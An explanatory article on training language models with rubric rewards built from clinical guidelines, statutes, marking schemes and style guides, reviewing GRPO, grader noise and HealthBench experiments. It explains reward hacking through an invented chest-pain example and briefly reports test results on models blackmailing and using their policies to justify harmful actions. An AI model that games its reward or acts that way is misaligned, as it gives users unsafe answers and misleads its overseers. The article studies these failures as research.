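# Training AI models on written professional standards: clinical guidelines, law, marking schemes and code style guides as rubrics

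## How a model is trained on a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, each worth a certain number of points. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics, and AI developers have recently begun using them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model answers a question, and a second model scores the answer against the rubric. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn more points. Several professions already have documents that set out how to do or judge their work, such as clinical guidelines for doctors, statutes for lawyers, marking schemes for examiners and style guides for programmers. If these documents could supply the criteria, developers would not need to invent a definition of good work for each field, but researchers disagree about how far the documents can do this.

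### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts. The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning typically follows, and it needs no examples to imitate. The model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

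What the model learns depends on how the reward is computed. In mathematics and programming, this can be very simple. For example, the training system in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) had an answer matcher, which compares the model's final answer with the known one, and a code executor, which runs the program the model wrote. A reward that a fixed check computes without anyone's judgement is called a verifiable reward. It is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

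A medical consultation has no single correct answer to compare a reply with. If someone tells a chatbot that their chest hurts, hundreds of differently worded replies would be good, and a reply can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but so long that the urgent part gets lost. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality among the things that matter at once in such answers. Legal memos have the same problem, and two competent lawyers may also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Code can still check some features of these answers, but mostly superficial ones. The checkers in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cover length, keywords, formatting, counts and simple structure. A script can confirm that a memo is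 under two pages and contains the word "negligence", but it can't judge whether the analysis of negligence is any good.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training a model on mathematics improves it at everything else. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, models trained with a verifiable reward scored 29.9 when trained on mathematics questions and 35.1 when trained on questions from the web. A model trained on chat requests, with a learned model supplying the reward, scored 61.2.

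The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare pairs of answers and trains a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Reward models need large numbers of comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. They also give one overall score without showing what earned it. Rubrics are an attempt to get closer to mathematics, where answers can be checked, and they are already used in large commercial systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes keeping rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and using a model to score answers against rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify.

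### From criteria to a reward

A rubric used for training is a set of weighted criteria that together score a response. Each criterion is one requirement that a response meets or fails, or in some schemes partly meets, and its weight is the number of points it carries. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea of a rubric to educational measurement. They say its criteria should be stated in ordinary language, explicitly organised, independent of one another, and worded so that separate evaluators can reach the same verdicts. Evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a response "asks how long the pain has lasted" than on whether it shows "good bedside manner".

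Two models take part. The trained model is the one whose behaviour the reward is shaping. The grader is another language model, which reads each response and returns a verdict on each criterion. (Papers often call the trained model the "policy" and the grader the "judge" or "verifier".)

The grader often needs more than the response. To decide whether an answer "states the correct dose", it needs a record of the correct dose for this patient. Material that ties a criterion to a particular case is called grounding. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a passage from a document, a reference solution, a code repository and a clinical chart. In the paper's method, only the grader receives the grounding. The trained model answers from the question alone, so it cannot earn points by copying the passage. The paper compares the grader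 to an examiner with an answer key. This arrangement suits an answer key better than a clinical chart, because a doctor needs the chart to answer at all.

Once the grader has returned its verdicts, something has to turn them into one number. The commonest rule, and the one that Gunjal and colleagues write down, is the weighted sum:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

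The result lies between 0 and 1, so scores from rubrics of different lengths can be compared. A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion ("matches the known answer") of weight 1. Some rubrics list faults. Mahmoud and colleagues give these a negative weight, and under their formula a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues get much the same effect by wording the criterion positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation". There are other rules for combining verdicts, and some of them would change the outcome of the example below.

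### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward of 0.6 means little by itself. On an easy question it may be poor and on a hard one excellent. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of this work, deals with this by comparing a model with itself. For each question the trained model writes a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and 32 in those of Bhattarai and colleagues. The grader scores them all against the same rubric, and each response receives an advantage:

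advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. A response with a positive advantage did better than the model's average on that question, so the algorithm raises the probability of every token in it, and it lowers those probabilities when the advantage is negative. Limits on the size of each step, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes gradual. Older methods estimated the average with a separate model, often about as large as the one being trained. GRPO doesn't need that model, which saves a good deal of computing.

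If every response in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens with pass-or-fail rewards on hard questions, where every attempt fails. A rubric's main benefit here is partial credit, which can rank imperfect answers. But the algorithm still receives only one number per response, without the scores on individual criteria, and it applies the same advantage to every sentence in the response, good or bad.

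### An invented example: chest pain

A user reports chest pain, and a developer has written this rubric for the reply:

- A: tells the user to get emergency care now (5 points)
- B: names warning signs (3 points)
- C: explains possible causes (2 points)
- D: advises rest (1 point)
- E: suggests follow-up (1 point)

The weights add up to 12. They look sensible, with emergency care worth nearly twice as much as anything else. The trained model writes four responses.

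| Response | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 8/12 | +3/12 | +0.97 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 7/12 | +2/12 | +0.65 |
| 3 | A | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | −5/12 | −1.62 |

The mean score is 5/12 and the standard deviation is about 3.1/12. Response 2 is worrying because it is informative and covers four of the five criteria but never tells a person with chest pain to get emergency care. Its advantage is about +0.65, so training makes it more likely. Response 3 gives only the most important advice, to get emergency care, but its advantage is zero, so training doesn't push its probability up or down.

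All twenty verdicts are right, but adding up the points lets four lesser criteria (7 points in total) outweigh the essential one, A (5 points). Giving A more weight would help, but the weight would have to exceed 9 before response 2 fell below this group's average.

The exact figures depend on how the advantages are calculated. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, as statisticians often do with small samples, lowers response 2's advantage to +0.56. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each response with the mean of the others instead of the mean of the whole group, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

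The other responses in the group matter more. If response 4 had also met A and B, the mean would have been 7/12, response 2 would have had an advantage of zero, and training would have discouraged the short, correct response 3. Response 1 gets the strongest push of the four, so a model that often writes replies like it may well end up favouring them. The danger is greatest when such replies are rare and the model's above-average attempts mostly look like response 2.

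If a model drifted from replies like response 3 to replies like response 2, its reward would rise from 5/12 to 7/12 while its advice became less safe. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality developers meant it to measure stays the same or gets worse. The term doesn't imply intent, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. When the DeepSeek-AI team trained a model against a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. With a rubric, the problem can come from the criteria and their weights, as it does here, or from grading errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that graders err mostly by accepting what they should reject.

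### Where written standards come in

The developer in the example made up the criteria and weights. A written standard, a published document that sets out how people in a field should do or judge their work, might have provided better-founded ones. Chen and colleagues already treat rubrics that draw on legal statutes and financial guidelines as a separate type. Four quite different kinds of standard matter most here.

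A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition, usually from a medical society or a health agency. Many guidelines also grade the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds people whether or not they agree with it, but its wording is general, and lawyers read it together with regulations and court decisions.

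A marking scheme sets out what earns marks on a particular exam question. It is the closest of the four standards to a rubric, since it comes with points and is written for graders.

A code style guide sets conventions for naming, layout and the use of a programming language, so that many people can work on the same code. Software can enforce some of these rules, such as a maximum line length, but others, such as "choose clear names", require judgement.

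Any of these standards can be used to train a model only if it can be checked and tied to the case. A standard can be checked if a grader can decide from the response and the grounding whether the response meets a requirement, and another grader would agree. It can be tied to the case if it is clear which of its requirements apply to this patient, client, script or program, and what meeting them would involve. A standard can easily meet one condition and not the other. A line-length rule is trivial to check and applies to every file in a project, but it captures little of what makes code good. A marking scheme is already tied to the case because it is written for a particular question. A statute may set a definite deadline and still leave open whether that deadline governs this client's claim. Whether a clinical guideline applies to a patient may depend on a second illness that the guideline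 never mentions.

Three views recur in the research. The first is that written standards can serve as the reward. Bhattarai and colleagues hold that this kind of training can be used for any task whose quality people can plausibly write down as a weighted checklist, and they name clinical summaries, legal drafting, educational assessment and code review. The second, which Gunjal and colleagues defend, is that a general rubric (one that stays the same for every question of a kind) misses what a particular question requires, so someone has to write a rubric for each question. The third, which the work of Mahmoud and colleagues supports, is that any checklist is only a stand-in for quality, and a model trained on it will learn to exploit the difference however carefully people write the criteria.

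## The view that written standards can serve as the reward

Bhattarai and colleagues, who call their method rubric-grounded reinforcement learning, make the broadest version of this claim. They think many fields already have checkable criteria and the grounding for them, and give clinical guidelines, legal frameworks, marking schemes and code style guides as examples.

They also say the method is a poor fit when quality is holistic, when grading would cost too much, or when the criteria are hard to specify without specialists. The last condition seems to exclude medicine and law. Written standards help the argument most on this point, because specialists in those fields have already written down much of what they expect of one another.

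### How the hidden passage works

Only the grader sees the passage each question is based on. It also gets a rubric. Each criterion lists the elements a good answer must contain, the terms to expect and a way to verify them. The grader can give full, partial or no credit for each criterion.

Suppose a technical report explains why a certain battery loses capacity in the cold. The rubric gives 4 points for the mechanism and 2 for the temperature at which the loss begins. If the trained model gets the mechanism right but the temperature wrong, a grader that compares the answer with the report awards 4 points out of 6. A grader without the report would have to rely on its own knowledge of batteries and might accept the wrong temperature.

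Bhattarai and colleagues expect the trained model to pick up habits more than facts, because it can't consult the report. They expect these habits, such as precise wording and justifying each step, to help on other tasks.

They suggest similar pairings for the professions: clinical reasoning with the patient's chart, code review with the proposed change and its tests, legal drafting with statutes and precedent, and feedback to students with a marking scheme. The statutes and the marking scheme are written standards that themselves serve as the grounding. The chart and the tests, however, provide facts about a case, so a separate document, perhaps a clinical guideline or a style guide, would have to supply the criteria. A clinical guideline can't also serve as the grounding, because it contains nothing about the patient.

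### Partial credit and grading noise

A pass-or-fail reward has two levels, so ties are more common than with a rubric. The chest-pain rubric has five pass-or-fail criteria, weighted 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. These can combine in 32 ways, but some combinations earn the same total, so there are 13 possible rewards. A single overall mark out of ten would have almost as many levels, but nobody could tell what a lost mark was for. Under the rubric, leaving out the warning signs always lowers the reward by 3/12.

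Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that a rubric makes the reward less noisy. Suppose the grader's score on each criterion is off by a random amount that averages zero, with variance τ². If the errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the weighted sum:

variance of the reward = τ² ÷ M_eff

M_eff = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

M_eff, the effective number of criteria, equals the actual number when the weights are equal and is smaller when they are uneven. For the chest-pain rubric it is 12² ÷ (25 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 144 ÷ 40 = 3.6, so the five criteria reduce noise about as well as three or four equally weighted ones would.

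Errors that the criteria share don't cancel. If a fluent answer leads the grader to score every criterion too high, adding the scores keeps the whole error. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes τ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ M_eff), and adding criteria doesn't shrink the τ² × ρ part. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) in the final reward when that of a single score is 0.30.

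| Rubric | M_eff | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five equal criteria | 5 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Chest-pain rubric | 3.6 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Chest-pain rubric, emergency care raised to 10 points | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

As the last row shows, fixing that rubric by giving the essential criterion enough weight to dominate also makes the reward depend more heavily on one verdict. With ρ at 0.4, even a hundred equally weighted criteria would be worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

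Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove correlated errors, and they offer the formula as a motivation, not a guarantee. Their setup makes some correlation likely because the grader scores all the criteria in a single call. Human raters are prone to a halo effect, in which their overall impression affects the marks they give for separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its graders score one criterion at a time in the main runs.

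Language models show the halo effect too, though perhaps no more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much essay marks for different traits moved together beyond what the essays' quality would explain. On one set of essays, the median for the model graders was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. A rubric's wording can add to the overlap. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that verdicts on the most similarly worded criteria were redundant 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

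Adding graders helps less than the averaging formula suggests when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, which made the panel worth about 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Several criteria are still probably better than one score, but the gain levels off early.

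### The experiment on scientific documents

Bhattarai and colleagues tested the method on documents from the Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which collects research funded by the US Department of Energy. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, analysed each document and wrote questions about it, each with a passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. This produced about 100,000 questions without anyone annotating the criteria by hand. They used a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for grading because each training step required scoring 2,048 answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

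| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward on held-out questions | 26.1 | 71.7 | +45.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53 | 85.44 | +0.91 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06 | 52.88 | +2.82 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22 | 33.93 | +8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA Main) | 24.24 | 32.32 | +8.08 |

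The rise in rubric reward to 71.7% is large, since supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached only 41.8%. But the same model graded both the training and the test, and the team had no measurements of whether human experts would agree with its grades. The result shows that the trained model learned to satisfy this grader on new questions. The authors acknowledge that some of the gain could come from exploiting the grader's weaknesses.

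The other four tests are better evidence because they have fixed answers and none came from the training documents. The GPQA gains need careful interpretation, although they look the most impressive. The original model scored about what random guessing would on GPQA's four-option questions. The Diamond set has only 198 questions, so its gain amounts to 16 more correct answers. Those questions are also in the Main set, so the two results aren't independent. All the figures come from a single training run.

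The team also didn't report how the fine-tuned model did on the four outside tests, and it didn't train a model on one overall score instead of a rubric. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from separate criteria and how much from practice at answering scientific questions.

The corpus contained research documents and no professional standards, which is the main gap in the evidence for the wider claim. The paper argues for extending the method to medicine, law and code but doesn't test it there. The extension is harder than it looks because GPT-OSS-120B wrote each question and its rubric together, so they matched from the start. In effect, each question had its own rubric, and the document supplied the facts. A clinical guideline doesn't describe a particular patient, so someone still has to work out which recommendations apply.

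Two medical projects come closer to testing whether general guidance is enough. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a set of reusable criteria for health questions. Models trained on them performed competitively with models trained on criteria people wrote for each question, and the reward cost much less to design. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited draft rubrics, then the researchers extracted general principles and replaced the physicians' rubrics with new ones based on those principles. On the same 7,034 questions, training with the new rubrics worked as well as training with the physicians' rubrics, and sometimes slightly better.

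These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to avoid commissioning thousands of rubrics from doctors. But they concern general principles of a good health answer, which are quite different from a guideline on treating high blood pressure. *ClinAlign* also kept a separate rubric for each question and changed only the rubrics' source.

### Accountability and revision

Another argument for this view is that when a developer relies on human ratings, the raters' own assumptions become part of the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. A written rule would have let a reviewer find and correct that assumption before training. Written criteria are also easier to update. When a policy changes, a developer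 using ratings has to relabel old data or collect more, whereas a written criterion can be edited, although the model would still need retraining.

Publishing a standard has a separate benefit. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that publishing this target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and gives them something specific to criticise. It adds that more intelligent models will still need such a document, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values a model should make.

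*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and proposes aligning AI to standards that the people affected have negotiated fairly. On this account, there must be institutions that give people a real say in the standard, as well as a written text. Professional standards have an advantage here over a company's internal rules, since a medical society or a legislature answers to people outside the AI industry. Some advocates of aligning AI to law make a similar argument.

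The advantage shrinks when a developer turns the standard into a reward. Guidelines may grade the strength of a recommendation, but the developer has to decide whether it is worth 5 points or 10, and the chest-pain example showed how much can depend on that choice. The developer also selects the recommendations, words the criteria and instructs the grader. An outsider could audit the reward only if the developer published those decisions along with the standard. Researchers who rewrite guidelines as decision trees or programs make some of these choices explicit, because they have to write out the conditions.

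### Training on laboratories' own policies

AI companies have been training models on their own written policies for several years. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic used about ten principles in ordinary language to train a model to be less harmful. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers in light of a principle and revised them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices, and this model supplied the reward. People still provided the ratings for helpfulness.

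Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human ratings. Bai and colleagues also hoped to make training more transparent, because nobody can read tens of thousands of ratings and understand their combined effect. They admitted choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

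A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of harm to the model. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted tighter control, so they broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true. A weighted sum of these estimates and some combinations of them went directly into the reward, alongside a learned model's score for helpfulness. The researchers had noticed that language models were more accurate at classifying one specific feature than at rating a reply against a whole policy.

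This method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The result depended on a capable grader, as the grader's accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

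This is probably the best demonstration that a written standard can be used as a reward. It is also an easier case than most professional standards would be, because the researchers used a simplified policy that covered four kinds of unsafe content and specified the type of response for each.

Later work taught models the policy itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that earlier methods used policies only to produce training labels, so the trained model never learned the text. OpenAI instead fine-tuned its reasoning models on examples that discussed the relevant policy, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that could consult the policies. This is nearly the opposite of the hidden-passage design. It may also be the more natural choice for professional standards, since doctors and lawyers should know the rules they are judged by.

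Anthropic also changed course in January 2026, when it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, and kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared these approaches using three documents built on the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added explanations, and a third added more detailed subrules. They trained models on texts discussing each document and then on examples of good behaviour. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One model misused its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

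In a related result, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Neither experiment used the document as a reward, but the results suggest that a rubric may lose something useful by keeping only the requirements, because clinical guidelines and court decisions often give reasons too.

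Companies still have to grade answers against these documents, and a general text has turned out to need supplementing for this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a per-case rubric as the same kind of object, except that the rubric takes the particular question into account. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this tailoring matters. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and gave the grader the full Model Spec. They write that the Spec is sufficient in theory, but grading became more accurate in practice when they added a short rubric for each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case.

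## The view that criteria must be written for each case

OpenAI's experience with the Model Spec fits a wider argument that a general standard is a source for criteria, but a reward is useful only if someone has written its criteria for one question.

A training example from Gunjal and colleagues shows the appeal of writing criteria for each case. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic), and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A general rubric can only include a criterion for getting the answer right. The rubric for this question includes criteria for applying a particular formula, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), and for recommending only about 150 mEq at first, since correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. Even a grader that knows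 little medicine can check for those numbers.

Someone has to combine the general guidance with this patient's weight and blood results, and they can make mistakes. The figure of 150 mEq came from a reference answer, so if that answer is wrong, the model will learn the wrong dose.

### HealthBench and how far physicians agree

Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, about 48,000 according to Gunjal and colleagues, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The *Health-SCORE* team notes that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months, and few fields could repeat that effort for every new set of training questions.

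Criteria from experts make a dependable reward only if experts can agree on whether an answer meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians. Each verdict recorded whether one response met one criterion, and two physicians usually judged the same pair. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is worse than it sounds, because 77% of verdicts were "met", and two people who ticked "met" at random that often would disagree only about 35% of the time. On a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, agreement between physicians ranged from about 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

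Differences in how strict they were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular combination of conversation, response and criterion, or from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Nobody can separate those two causes, because no physician judged the same case twice.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when it had no such problem. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). People who write criteria can therefore expect somewhat more consistent verdicts if they fill in missing facts about a case, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

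All these figures concern 34 HealthBench criteria that are used across many conversations. Physicians may well agree more often on criteria written for a single conversation, such as whether an answer "recommends about 150 mEq", but Borgohain and Mariathas had no data on these.

### Rubrics as Rewards

The main experiment behind this view comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues posted in July 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. They gave a language model a question and its reference answer and asked it to write a rubric. The model was told to write criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up, and to label each one as essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). GPT-4o wrote about 20,000 medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote about as many for science, with 7.5 criteria each on average. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model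 from Alibaba, with GPT-4o mini as the grader.

In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark out of ten instead of adding up points. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on the grader's rating without a rubric.

A fixed general rubric did worse than the per-case ones. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people tend to make on it. But their general rubric was only four sentences asking for an accurate, complete, concise and useful response. A clinical guideline contains far more than that, so the result is weak evidence against written standards. The team also added up the four criteria with equal weights, so the general rubric differed from the best per-case version in its scoring method as well as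 its criteria.

A second, more informative experiment compared model-written rubrics with the physicians' own. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| Direct rating by the grader | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
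| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9 |

In the last five rows the grader always gave a single overall mark. The rows differ in what it read first.

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but it scored only 0.3 points higher (32.0 versus 31.7), which is too little to support that claim. What looks like the same setup scored 35.9 in this comparison and 37.2 elsewhere in the paper, a difference more than four times as large.

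Compared with direct rating, a reference answer added 7.8 points and a rubric written without one added 8.1. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added 12.0, well below the 15.9 expected if the two gains were separate. The reference answer and the rubric probably help in much the same way, by showing the grader what a good answer to the question contains. This supports tying the reward to the case, but gives weaker support to the idea that doing so requires a list of criteria.

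Listing criteria seems to help, since turning reference answers into rubrics raised the score by 4.2 points over showing the grader the reference answers directly. Some of that gain may reflect what the rubric writer knew, though. When Gunjal and colleagues had different models write rubrics without reference answers, the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the highest score, close to the physicians' 34.8.

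Surprisingly, the physicians' rubrics did not perform best, even though the test used physician-written rubrics of the same kind. A model can apparently write the criteria if it has a good reference answer. Someone still has to produce that answer, and without it the criteria may become vague. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when a model writes criteria from its own knowledge, they tend to emphasise surface qualities such as clarity and coherence over the facts a task depends on.

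Models also seem poor at predicting mistakes. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference to the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing useful ones requires human intuition about how a model will fail. *DR Tulu* (2025) avoids some of this guesswork by adding criteria during training. A language model first writes a rubric from search results. It then reads the trained model's latest answers and adds criteria for the strengths and faults it finds. As in the work of Bhattarai and colleagues, the reward draws on material that the trained model can't see, but in *DR Tulu* the criteria change as the model does.

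### Reusable criteria, chosen for each case

*Health-SCORE*'s reusable criteria performed competitively with the physicians' per-case ones, but its design has much in common with the per-case view because it selects criteria for each conversation. The team took the physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench, conversations about health data such as test results and clinical notes, and grouped those with similar meanings. With experts reviewing the groups, it reduced them to 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information that the user never reported. A language model rates the relevance of each one to a given conversation, and only the relevant ones count towards the reward. An average of 11.5 criteria remain per conversation, close to the 10.5 in the physicians' own rubrics.

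The table shows how Qwen3-8B, another small open model, scored on the health-data conversations with different criteria.

| Criteria | Average number per conversation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One general instruction | 1 | 27.8 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 for each conversation | 7.8 | 32.1 |
| All 29 reusable criteria | 29 | 5.1 |
| Relevant ones selected from the 29 | 11.5 | 34.5 |

The reusable criteria worked very badly without selection. The larger Qwen3-32B did better, but its score still fell from 41.6 to 27.9. So criteria can be worded generally as long as the ones that apply to each case are selected, and a long guideline would need the same kind of selection.

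These scores aren't comparable with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who used a different model and a broader set of conversations. In both studies, though, criteria that a model wrote for each case without expert material did worse than criteria that drew on it. The expert material in *Health-SCORE* was the physicians' rubrics, which did better than new criteria written for each case even after the team had removed most of the rubrics' detail. The source of the criteria may matter at least as much as whether they are specific to the case.

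*Health-SCORE* saves expert time, but the saving is easy to overstate. Two experts checked its 29 criteria over several weeks, while HealthBench took 262 physicians most of a year. The 29 criteria depend on those physicians' earlier work, so a field without its own HealthBench would have to start from something else. A written standard is an obvious candidate, but *Health-SCORE* didn't try one.

A grader can also apply some of the criteria only if it already knows the diagnoses or guidelines they refer to. One requires "the correct differential diagnoses" (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), and another requires the response to follow the latest guidelines for the condition. A third criterion, "The answer should provide a combination therapy", would be bad advice for many patients. It is harmless for them only if the selection step leaves it out, and that step matched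 the physicians' choice of criteria 83% of the time.

A fixed rubric can work when every case has the same requirements. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team reduced the explanations to four criteria: keep the user's intent, keep the names and numbers, be specific, and write a well-formed query. Combined with a measure of search success, this rubric improved results by up to 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards. The grader could check each criterion by comparing the rewrite with the original question. A grader can't check the dose in the bicarbonate answer this way, because the question doesn't contain the right dose.

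### A comparison that points the other way

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compared the options more directly. They had a language model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of around 11 criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with four rewards. Their general rubric asked for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

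| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| General rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Direct rating | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Per-case rubric | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

On HealthBench, the per-case rubric came last, behind even a grader with no guidance. It had the best overall average only because of IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions on matters such as length, format and keywords. On the other six tests, the general rubric averaged 52.8 and the per-case rubric 52.3.

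The IFEval result makes sense, since every request in that test sets its own requirements and a general criterion such as "clear" can't capture them. The HealthBench result is harder to reconcile with Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics beat rating against a reference by 4.2 points, whereas here they lost by 8.7. Only about 14% of the training questions were medical, and no physician had written or checked the rubrics. A rubric built from a single web document may also direct the grader towards whatever that document covered. A case-specific rubric evidently doesn't always beat a general one, at least when a model writes it unsupervised.

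### Keeping only what several models propose

A bad criterion does more damage than a single grading error because the grader applies it to every answer to that question. Developers can reduce the risk by drawing criteria from more than one model. RubricHub, a dataset of prompts with model-written rubrics, pools criteria from several models and refines them from coarse to fine. The dataset covers medicine, writing, chat and instruction following, and its rubrics can be long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept those with 5 to 60 criteria for its training runs.

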